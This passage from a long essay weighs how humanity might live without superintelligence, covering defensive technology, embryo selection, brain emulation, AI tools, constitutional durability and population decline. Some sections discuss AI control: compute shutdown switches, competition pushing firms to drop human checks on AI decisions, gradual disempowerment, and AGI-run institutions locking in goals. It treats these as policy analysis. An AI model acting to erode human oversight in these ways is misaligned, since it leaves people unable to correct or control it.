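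The Philadelphian system is also a discouraging precedent for a plan meant to last centuries, since it collapsed after about 70 years into a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Its members had a common language and a recent shared revolution, which today's great powers lack. Deudney's proposal is still the most attractive of these arrangements for people who want to be able to correct their mistakes, because it doesn't depend on finding a ruler they can trust forever.

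### Making defence easier than attack

Assadi's remaining condition, an overwhelming defensive advantage, would reduce the need for agreement. The sea in effect gave this advantage to some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean. They kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them until navigation improved. Assadi speculates that the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies in the same way, but that is tens of billions of years away and wouldn't help people on Earth.

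Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to create such advantages deliberately. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls his approach "d/acc", where "d" can mean defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" means acceleration. Inventors would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as secure software, better ways of checking information, and protection against disease. Buterin points to mountainous Switzerland as a place where easy defence has helped people govern themselves. He prefers defences that don't need an authority to decide who is dangerous, so his approach is almost the opposite of the freedom tag.

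Far-ultraviolet light is one biological defence with measured results. Lamps that emit light at a wavelength of 222 nanometres can inactivate bacteria and viruses in the air, while the outer layers of skin and the surface of the eye absorb most of the light before it reaches vulnerable cells. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five lamps while continuously releasing *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria into a room-sized chamber ventilated at three air changes an hour. The lamps reduced the steady level of live bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. Manuela Buonanno and colleagues (2024) later found that four lamps reduced an airborne mouse virus by 99.8% in an occupied room where staff cleaned mouse cages.

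These results are impressive partly because the lamps can work against a disease before anyone has identified it. But cleaner air doesn't reduce infections by the same percentage, since people also infect one another at close range, by touch and in places without lamps. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

Suppose that 90% of a disease's infections spread through shared indoor air, and that lamps prevent 90% of those infections wherever people install them. If each patient would otherwise infect two others, an outbreak would shrink once lamps covered about 62% of indoor exposure. If each would infect four, the lamps would have to cover about 93%. If each would infect more than about five, even complete coverage wouldn't stop the outbreak on its own. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a defence that works very well in one room may need to be in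 nearly every room, and why people would want vaccines and masks as well.

The next problem is getting people to pay for the lamps. Someone who installs one protects many strangers, most of whom will never notice that they avoided an infection, so markets will probably supply too few. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) illustrates how much difference a visible danger makes with the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Its sales never recovered after three crashes, and competitors learned to build safer aircraft. Refrigerator manufacturers also dealt with a visible danger when they replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with CFCs. These were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer for everyone.

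DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, eventually supported the change to other chemicals. Nielsen notes that the company had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the new market. Governments could create similar incentives by buying lamps for public buildings or setting standards for indoor air. They could also tax dangerous products, as economists recommend when a sale harms people who took no part in it. But harm that hasn't happened yet is hard to price. Official American estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide have ranged from less than $10 to more than $200, and Nielsen thinks the danger from an AI system would be much harder to value.

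Nielsen also expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of cheap, simple methods of mass destruction, including some that no defence could stop, so not building it would give defenders more time.

Defences look least promising against superintelligence itself. A country could protect its people from many engineered diseases without knowing which one was coming, but it would be reckless to assume that human-level planners could indefinitely defend themselves against a far more capable mind. Assadi's defensive advantage would therefore have to include a way to stop a neighbour from building such a mind, which would again require an agreement.

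In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considers giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would keep running only if they received weekly authorisation from three international bodies. He sees this as a fallback if weaker measures, such as legal liability, fail. A year or two could be valuable in an emergency, but a lasting future without superintelligence would require countries to keep such controls working for centuries, even when no danger was visible.

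## Making people and institutions more capable without superintelligence

Inspectors, judges and negotiators would have to run any ban or treaty, and their successors would have to keep it running for centuries. Bostrom suggested that superintelligent planning might eventually make civilisation safer, so people who refuse superintelligence need another way to improve judgement. They could try to raise more intelligent people or give people better tools, and either way humans would still make the decisions.

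### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and clinics already test some of them for single-gene diseases. To select for intelligence, a clinic would read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a "polygenic score". It would then transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) examines how much choosing among a couple's embryos could raise IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then raise IQ by an average of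 11.5 points compared with picking one at random. The post compares this gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

A simple formula shows what the result depends on. The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is

*G* = *e*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *e*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws typically exceeds the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R*² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score explains. The formula halves *R*² because only about half of genetic variation occurs between siblings. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 7.5 points implies a score that explains 50% of the differences, which by many estimates is roughly everything that genes contribute.

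Real scores explain much less. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from real genomes, using the scores then available. *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that choosing the best of five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, would gain about 2.5 IQ points. By the formula, their score explained about 4% of the differences. The table extends both results to other numbers of embryos.

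| Embryos to choose from | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain with the 2019 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.0 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, whereas a genetic score as accurate as Shulman and Bostrom assumed would multiply it by three and a half. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common genetic variants explain only about a third of the differences in current intelligence scores, which would cap the gain from ten embryos at about 9 IQ points. Many embryos also fail to implant or are miscarried, so parents often don't have a child from the best one. When Branwen included such losses for two groups of real IVF patients, the gain fell below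 one point.

Polygenic scores have improved since then. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, calculates a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos and notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Parents would therefore be unlikely to notice the gain in their own child, though an average gain of 6 points across millions of children would still matter.

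A score can also look more useful for choosing between embryos than it is, because it may work partly by identifying people's ancestry or the kind of home their parents provide, which siblings share. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a comparison of companies' claims, explains that developers have to test their scores on pairs of siblings to find out how much predictive power remains. Even for height, which is easier to predict than IQ, Karavani and colleagues found that the highest-scoring child grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of large families. Those families averaged ten children, so guessing would have been right about a tenth of the time.

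Companies such as Herasight and Nucleus already sell genetic scores for embryos, and Branwen dates the first birth after selection on several traits to 2020. Live Science (2026) warns that scientists have not agreed how accurate a score must be for selecting embryos, and that companies have little reason to reveal the studies behind their products. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer risk and found mostly modest differences between embryos. It does not support using such scores on their own in routine care.

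### A generation at a time

Even if embryos could be selected using a perfect genetic score, a child conceived in 2027 would not become an experienced scientist or minister until the 2050s, and each further round of ordinary selection would add another 20 to 30 years.

The effect on a whole generation would also be small at first, because most parents don't use IVF. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans ever will. Suppose 10% of children gain 3 IQ points each and otherwise resemble everyone else. The share of those children with an IQ above 145 would nearly double, from 0.13% to 0.26%, but their generation would have only about 9% more such people. If the same 10% gained 11.5 points, the generation would have about 85% more.

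Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations. They thought it could go much further if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Laboratories could then practise what they call iterated embryo selection:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and select the best.
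2. Turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Ten rounds would take about five years instead of two or three centuries, although the children would still need decades to grow up. Branwen guessed that the technique was more than ten years away and might cost between $1 million and $100 million. To avoid inbreeding, a laboratory would need many donors or would have to devote much of its selection to removing harmful variants. The children would also be less closely related to the people raising them. No one would know how well the scores worked for genomes unlike those of any living person.

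Enhancement is therefore far too slow to help if developers build superintelligence in the next few years. It could help only after a decades-long halt. A halt of 80 years, which Yudkowsky and Soares think might be enough, would leave time for about three generations.

### Enhanced researchers and copied brains

Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement because they think alignment is too hard for today's researchers, who may not get a second try after a serious mistake. More intelligent people might solve the problem, or at least recognise when a plan was going to fail. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

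The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar plan, which he calls an "enhanced human labor" path. Developers who want an AI to do alignment research probably have to give it at least roughly human values first, which is part of the problem they want it to solve. Enhanced people might have human values by default. But Carlsmith also points out that anyone who thinks an AI capable of alignment research still couldn't solve alignment has to explain why enhanced people would do better. Human values are also only a partial safeguard, because they have always included ambition and cruelty.

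Carlsmith's path could also use whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the parts together. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes as the animal learns, so the fly map is an early step towards emulation.

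Emulation, if it worked, would add skilled researchers without the wait for children to grow up. A laboratory could copy an experienced researcher, and 1,000 copies running at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years' worth of work every year. But the copies would need a lot of computing, which a halt would probably restrict. Someone could also edit the copies or make millions of obedient ones, which would bring back the rapidly copying digital minds that make competition so dangerous in Assadi's scenarios. The knowledge needed for emulation might also help someone build a nonhuman machine mind.

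### Whether enhancement leads to the same transition

Iterated selection might be the biological route to the singularity that Vinge had in mind. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *iterated embryo selection* notes that the technique could itself lead to superintelligence. A world that banned intelligent machines but pushed iterated selection as far as possible might delay the transition to superintelligence by only a few decades.

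Carlsmith would still count such a world as one that never built superintelligent AI. One reader replied that humanity could keep making itself more capable, carefully and deliberately, perhaps forever. People might eventually become largely artificial and far more capable than anything built this century, so the reader found it odd to say they had refused superintelligence.

The speed of change matters more than what we call it. If each step takes 25 years, parents and governments can see how one generation turns out before choosing the next, and people born without enhancement will outnumber enhanced people for a long time. An AI that improves itself might leave people only weeks to notice a mistake, and emulations would be nearly as fast. Embryo selection with today's polygenic scores would keep nearly everyone within the existing range of human ability. People who want a lasting human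 future could accept that kind of selection and still refuse emulation and repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory.

They might have trouble sticking to that, however. A country whose rivals were raising exceptionally able children would be under pressure to do the same, and it could select embryos in secret because doing so needs only a clinic. Branwen expects that if IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. Scores are also considerably less accurate for people without European ancestry, so selection could widen existing inequalities. Karavani and colleagues recall that eugenics in the early twentieth century led to forced sterilisation and mass murder, which is a good reason to keep governments out of these choices.

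Besides intelligence, steering requires people to care about distant consequences and work with their rivals. A more intelligent population might also invent dangerous technologies as quickly as it learned to control them. Enhancement would help most with foresight, but that help would come decades from now, and better tools could arrive much sooner.

### Tools that leave decisions to people

Aguirre defines a tool as an AI system that lacks at least one of the three properties that make up AGI, which are intelligence, generality and autonomy. A tool could be extremely intelligent but narrow, like a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one kind of task. An assistant may be intelligent and general but wait for instructions at each step. Aguirre thinks people can control such tools, and he would let people combine them into larger systems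 under human oversight. Regulators would then have to examine the whole system, because several harmless parts could together have all three properties.

Breast screening is a good example of what a tool can do. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their X-rays read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of software. The software first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest risk. Doctors using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. They still decided which women to recall. These early results did not show whether the software saved lives, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

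Medical tools would make it easier to live without superintelligence, though they would not directly help anyone govern. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other research can continue during a halt, with help from narrow AI. The more diseases people can cure this way, the less pressure there will be to end the halt early.

Forecasting tools would help more directly with steering. Governments often debate policies without recording what they expect them to do. Software could make thousands of dated predictions, compare them with what happened and show officials which kinds of forecast to trust. It would be least useful for unprecedented disasters, because there would be few past cases to check its forecasts against.

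In negotiations, software could search many possible settlements for one that both sides prefer to conflict. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a language model write statements for small groups of people who disagreed about political questions in Britain. Participants generally preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. But they had little reason to lie, whereas governments discussing weapons have good reason to, and Fearon's problem of private information would remain if each side misled the software.

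### Whether a tool stays a tool

The Swedish trial also illustrates why AI tools that assist workers might come to replace them. Much of the saving came from using one radiologist instead of two, and a hospital that trusted the software could save more by removing the remaining radiologist. Aguirre notes that large technology companies want AI that replaces workers largely or entirely, because they could then capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output. He says the companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

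Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to have the same effect on businesses that use AI. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on close human oversight may fall behind those that don't. Human review causes a larger relative slowdown as software gets faster. If a program drafts a decision in one minute and a person takes ten minutes to check it, skipping the check makes the process 11 times as fast. If the program needs only one second, skipping the check makes the process about 600 times as fast.

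Aviation shows that people can resist this pressure for a long time. For decades, autopilots have flown airliners for most of each flight, yet regulators still require two pilots. Every airline has to follow the rule, so none loses business by obeying it, and a crash would be obvious to everyone. Similar rules could keep people in charge of medical decisions or bank loans. They would be harder to maintain in armed forces, where a rival may not follow them and a few seconds' delay can lose a battle.

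Aguirre's proposal to hold developers strictly liable for dangerous systems would also make autonomy less profitable. It would work best when a victim can identify a specific injury and the system that caused it. Courts would struggle to assign blame if a million companies each gave a little more authority to software and the public slowly lost control of the economy.

### Losing influence without a takeover

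Kulveit and colleagues call this slow loss "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can do nearly everything that people now do, that need disappears, and so does much of the reason to treat people well, even if no AI system is plotting against anyone.

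People earn money mainly by doing useful work, and how they spend it influences what businesses produce. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If companies replaced workers with AI, more money would go to the owners of machines, or to other machines, and the economy would respond less to what most people want.

This could happen while people still felt prosperous. If the economy grew by 3% a year for 25 years while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30%, output would more than double and total pay would end up about 5% higher, even though workers' share of economic power had halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of decline relative disempowerment. In their worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

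Culture also depends on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after the communities that adopted it fail. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now easily imitate it.

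Governments have often extended rights and education because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would also make the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could use those profits to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

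The full version of the argument depends on machines that can do almost any intellectual work better and more cheaply than people, but not on superintelligence. A world that enforced Aguirre's limits might never build such machines. But narrower tools could still replace many workers and concentrate wealth, so a ban on superintelligence would reduce the danger without removing it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

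### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out much of how societies behave. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss of control but none that restrains it, as if people would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, for example, they withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of disempowerment could likewise produce strikes, new political parties or bans long before machines had taken most jobs. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity", and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could be as disruptive as the technology itself.

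Jedlička also borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He uses the history of weapons to show how society and technology shape each other. That example is awkward for an optimist, since people repeatedly adopted new weapons, from mechanised guns to nuclear bombs, partly because they feared that their rivals would.

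Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without serious conflict is unlikely. But his criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is a little unfair, since they do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they explain why each attempt might fail. A country that resisted successfully could also end up poorer and weaker than its neighbours, as a band of foragers that refused to farm would have. Social conflict on the scale he expects would itself be dangerous.

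Examples from existing societies also suggest that people could keep control after their labour lost its value, provided that they secured their votes, property and legal rights beforehand. Retired people in democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote and own property. Many governments that live on oil revenue answer poorly to their citizens. Norway also receives large oil revenues but remains democratic, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Strikes and tax revolts work only while employers and governments still need the people taking part, so resistance has a much better chance if it comes early.

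### Signs that steering is improving or failing

Some of these changes would show up in figures that governments already collect or could easily start collecting.

| What to watch | Steering is improving | Steering is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output, about 60% in the United States | It holds, or ownership of capital spreads as it falls | It falls while ownership stays concentrated |
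| Consumer spending, about 70% of US output | Production still follows what households buy | A growing share of output goes to machines serving other machines |
| Government revenue | It comes from many people | It comes from a few AI companies |
| Human checks on AI decisions | Checkers catch most mistakes | Checkers approve nearly everything |
| Official forecasts | They become more accurate, and policies change in response | Nobody records them or acts on them |
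| Response to new dangers | The delay between warning and action shrinks | Technology spreads faster than rules can follow |

No single measure would be conclusive, since labour's share can fall because of a recession or a change in accounting, and consumer spending can fall because people save more. Such explanations would be much less plausible if several of these measures fell together for years.

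How well people check AI output is easier to test directly. Airport managers insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. Hospitals, banks and ministries could likewise plant errors in the output of their AI systems and publish how many their staff caught. They could also switch a system off for a week each year to see whether staff can still do their work without it. If they can't, they are no longer free to reject what it recommends.

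## Whether values, population and institutions would last for centuries

People who learned to guide humanity's future well would still have to pass the task to successors who never agreed to their plan. At 25 years per generation, a thousand years would include 40 such handovers. The history of constitutions and states gives some idea of how often institutions survive them.

### The record of constitutions

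A written constitution is an attempt to bind later generations. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years. About 7% ended within two years, half ended within 18, and 19% lasted at least 50.

Something with a half-life of 18 years has a nearly 4% chance of ending each year. A ban on superintelligence would have to be about 30 times as durable to have a 90% chance of lasting 80 years.

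Constitutions last much longer than average in some places. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America, which lasted a mean of 43 years. None of the 25 countries in that group has written a new one this century. But Elkins and colleagues found that the worldwide average lifespan fell from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 years since.

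Ginsburg and Melton think constitutions usually fail because a leader finds the limits inconvenient, often during a war or other crisis. A leader who can change the rules legally has less reason to throw them out. By their estimate, a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment for ten years, and Bolivia replaced it after three. Norway's dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to how easily Norwegians can change it. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

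Drafters may not be able to make a constitution flexible just by writing an easy amendment rule. Ginsburg and Melton reported in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014) that the rule predicts change less well than a country's "amendment culture", meaning how often the country is used to amending its constitution.

A law can also outlast the constitution it was passed under. France abolished slavery in 1848. It has since been through a coup, an empire, a German occupation and several new constitutions, but no French government has made slavery legal again. People who want a ban on superintelligence to last should therefore care less about preserving the treaty than about making its purpose seem obvious to whoever writes the next treaty.

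### States, and the few institutions that reached a thousand years

States last longer than constitutions, but not long enough to be reassuring. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 states from before 1800 with the method medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, so a few lasted for millennia. According to the website Resilience, a second database, with 291 entries, gave similar results.

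Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the form of government made very little difference. The headline is misleading, because 200 years is the age at which a state's risk of ending stops rising, not the average lifespan. He also cautioned that modern technology and economic ties may make today's states more stable.

The finding depends on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts complete collapse, but also the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another, which might hardly have changed most people's lives. Kemp also left out city-states and 30 other doubtful cases, including the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, so the data omit some famously durable governments. An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

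A few institutions have lasted a thousand years or more. The papacy and the Japanese imperial house are both at least about 1,500 years old. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, traces its founding to 578 and remained independent until 2006. Some of these had good ways of finding successors. Cardinals elect the pope, and the Kongō family sometimes adopted a capable son-in-law when it lacked a suitable heir.

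But the institutions changed a great deal. Japanese emperors spent most of the past 800 years without real power. The popes lost their territory in 1870, and in 1965 the Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom after centuries of punishing heretics. An organisation that enforced a ban on superintelligence would have to keep its power and its purpose, which is harder than continuing to exist. The institutions that survived are also a tiny, unrepresentative sample of all the companies, dynasties and religions people have founded.

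### How AGI could make an order permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make far greater stability possible. They think an institution run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their claim is about what would be feasible, and they don't say that it is likely. It would work roughly as follows:

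1. The founders record their goals in detail, perhaps by storing AI systems or emulated human minds that understand them and can judge new cases.
2. Machines keep many copies of this record in different places, compare them regularly and repair any errors.
3. AGI systems that share the goals, and that the institution can test and restore, replace human officials, police and soldiers.
4. The institution has enough economic and military power that no rival can overthrow it.

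The second step is the easiest to believe. Suppose each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of developing an error at a given position each year, and once a year machines restore the version that at least two copies share. An error survives only if at least two copies fail at the same position in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion.

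The third step is much more doubtful because it assumes that people can give AGI the goals they intend. Even a perfectly preserved goal may be hard to apply to a situation that the people who set it never imagined. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century might determine the very long-run future, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail, but nobody has tested any of it.

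If Finnveden and his co-authors are right, the most reliable way to prevent superintelligence forever would be to put AGI in charge of preventing it. Aguirre's limits would rule that out, and anyone who distrusts superintelligence has reason to distrust AGI in that role too.

### What people have to rely on instead

Without AGI, a society can still store its laws perfectly, but people have to learn what the laws are for. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the reasons for a ban, those reasons would have a 67% chance of surviving 40 generations. At 95%, the chance would be 13%. Teachers could improve these odds by going back to the original documents instead of relying on what their own teachers told them, much as scientists check an old result by repeating the experiment.

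Human police and soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by hardliners collapsed within three days of starting. Perfectly loyal machines would have obeyed the order. But soldiers who can refuse orders can also join a revolt against a good government, so relying on human enforcers makes both good and bad governments less stable.

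A ban could also end when a new leader takes over. The table illustrates this risk with hypothetical numbers. It assumes that every leader keeps the ban until leaving office and that each successor has a fixed chance of abandoning it.

| Chance that a successor abandons the ban | Ban lasts 1,000 years if leaders change every 10 years | If they change every 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% |
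| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

Leaders who served for a century would make an enormous difference, provided that they didn't change their minds.

### Whether much longer lives would help

Vinge thought much longer lives might be one of the most important contributions to humanity's safety. Very long-lived people would have a stake in the distant future and would eventually remember the distant past. He compared them to the first people to reach ages between 35 and 65, whose experience may have helped their tribes. He rejected the worry that they would deaden society, because every very old person we have known was also frail, so nobody knows what very old people with young bodies and minds would be like.

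This could work even if medicine never eliminated death. An American in their mid-twenties has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level indefinitely would have about a 61% chance of living another 500 years, so many of the people who negotiated a ban could still be alive to explain it.

Rulers who did not age might also still be in power centuries later. Past reigns offer a little reassurance. According to *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, which covers rulers since 1354, rulers in Western and Northern Europe lived longer as time went on but also came to the throne later. Their reigns did not get longer, and in Western Europe they got shorter. But those rulers still aged and died, which let their heirs succeed them, while the heir of an ageless ruler might never take the throne.

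Powerful people can hold back new ideas without ruling a country. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after 452 leading life scientists died in mid-career, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in the dead scientists' fields. Some of that work became unusually influential. If eminent people stayed in charge of journals and grants for centuries, some mistakes could last as long.

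Term limits would help, although leaders sometimes evade them. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Elkins and colleagues contrast this with Mexico, where widespread respect for the constitution has protected the one-term limit on presidents. A society of very long-lived people could let them teach, advise and testify for as long as they liked but hold office only once. That would preserve their memory of why the ban exists, but it would bring back the frequent successions that make the first column of the table so discouraging.

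### Selection when nobody changes their mind

A society's values can change even if all its members keep their own, because some groups have more children or win more wars than others. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could eliminate everything people care about. In one, people who have copied their minds onto computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, people remain conscious, but competition replaces love, art and play with constant drudgery. Bostrom presents both only as possibilities, and argues that past progress gives us little reason to trust that evolution will keep going in a good direction.

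Both scenarios would happen fastest with digital minds, so if humanity rejected emulation as well as superintelligence, it would have much more time. But Bostrom thinks selection would also act on ordinary people, because their desires no longer lead them to have as many children as they could raise. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would eventually evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control, unless a culture that encouraged large families spread first.

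He considers two remedies. One is to prevent highly competitive but worthless ways of life from arising, which he thinks would require a completely static society. The other, which he prefers, is to change which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing the harmful ones and subsidising those worth keeping. But a country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals and eventually lose out to them. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

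This conclusion is too strong for human societies that have stopped growing. If a country's humane policies reduced its growth by half a percentage point a year, a rival that started equal would have an economy about 12 times as large after 500 years. But limits on energy and materials will end growth. After that, the same policies might leave the country permanently 20% poorer than its rival. A country can survive being 20% poorer, particularly if it has allies or nuclear weapons. Selection would still favour the richer country, but too weakly to settle the outcome in a few centuries.

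### Hanson on too little selection and too much

The economist Robin Hanson worries that there is now too little selection among cultures. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that humanity used to have many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease eliminated those with harmful customs. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few huge cultures, and wealth shields these from the consequences of harmful customs. Customs now change faster than ever, while selection against harmful changes is much weaker.

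Hanson compares cultures to companies. Many companies develop bad habits and fail, but the economy survives because others replace them. If there were only three or four companies in the world, their bad habits would be a disaster. His main example of a bad cultural habit is having too few children. He expects the dominant culture to shrink until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, replace it.

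Customs can help a culture spread without being good, which is one difficulty with this argument. Conquest and slavery enriched many of the societies that practised them. Societies can also abandon a harmful custom before it destroys them. The share of British adults who smoke fell from nearly half in the early 1970s to about one in eight today because researchers showed that smoking kills and governments acted on the evidence. But smoking does its damage within a lifetime, and doctors can compare smokers with non-smokers. Hanson's worry is more convincing for mistakes that take centuries to show, especially if every large society is making the same one.

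His earlier paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes the opposite danger. Colonists spreading through space can either stop to develop each new place or use up its resources to launch more ships. Those who launch sooner reach the next places first, so their descendants dominate the frontier even if most people back home would never live that way.

This effect could be strong. Suppose one settlement and all its descendants each found a new settlement every 100 years, while another settlement and its descendants do so every 200 years. After 1,000 years, the faster group would have 1,024 settlements and the slower group 32, so 97% of the settlements would belong to the faster group.

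Expansion would therefore undermine the safety that people hoped to gain from settling other worlds. Bostrom suggests postponing large-scale colonisation until a singleton can ensure that settlers and their descendants obey its basic laws, but his method relies on controlling what the colonists want. People without the technology to do that could instead limit the number of settlements and agree in advance who owns which places. That looks possible within the solar system, where others could see a launch coming, but not between the stars.

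### A shrinking population

A population stays constant if women have about 2.1 children on average, slightly more than two because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. Women in the United States have about 1.6. The table shows how a population of 10 billion, roughly the peak that the United Nations expects later this century, would change at several constant birth rates.

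| Children per woman | After 10 generations (about 250 years) | After 20 generations (about 500 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 170 million | 3 million |
| 1.6 | 0.7 billion | 43 million |
| 1.8 | 2.1 billion | 460 million |
| 2.1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

At 1.6 children per woman, each generation is about 76% as large as the one before. The population would fall to the 3 billion of Vinge's Golden Age after about four or five generations, and then keep falling.

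In *After the Spike* (2025), Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that nothing will automatically stop such a decline. No country with good long-term records has returned to replacement after its average fell below 1.9 children per woman. They want the population to stabilise, because more people make more discoveries and share the cost of things like hospitals and research. They also oppose forcing anyone to have children. After Romania banned most abortions in 1966, its birth rate nearly doubled within a year, but it soon fell again as people found ways around the law, and thousands of women died from unsafe abortions.

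Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out what a shrinking population would do to progress in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In the simplest version of his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If it starts out growing at a rate *g* and the population shrinks at a rate *η*, the total growth still to come is

∫₀^∞ *g*e^(−*ηt*) d*t* = *g*/*η*

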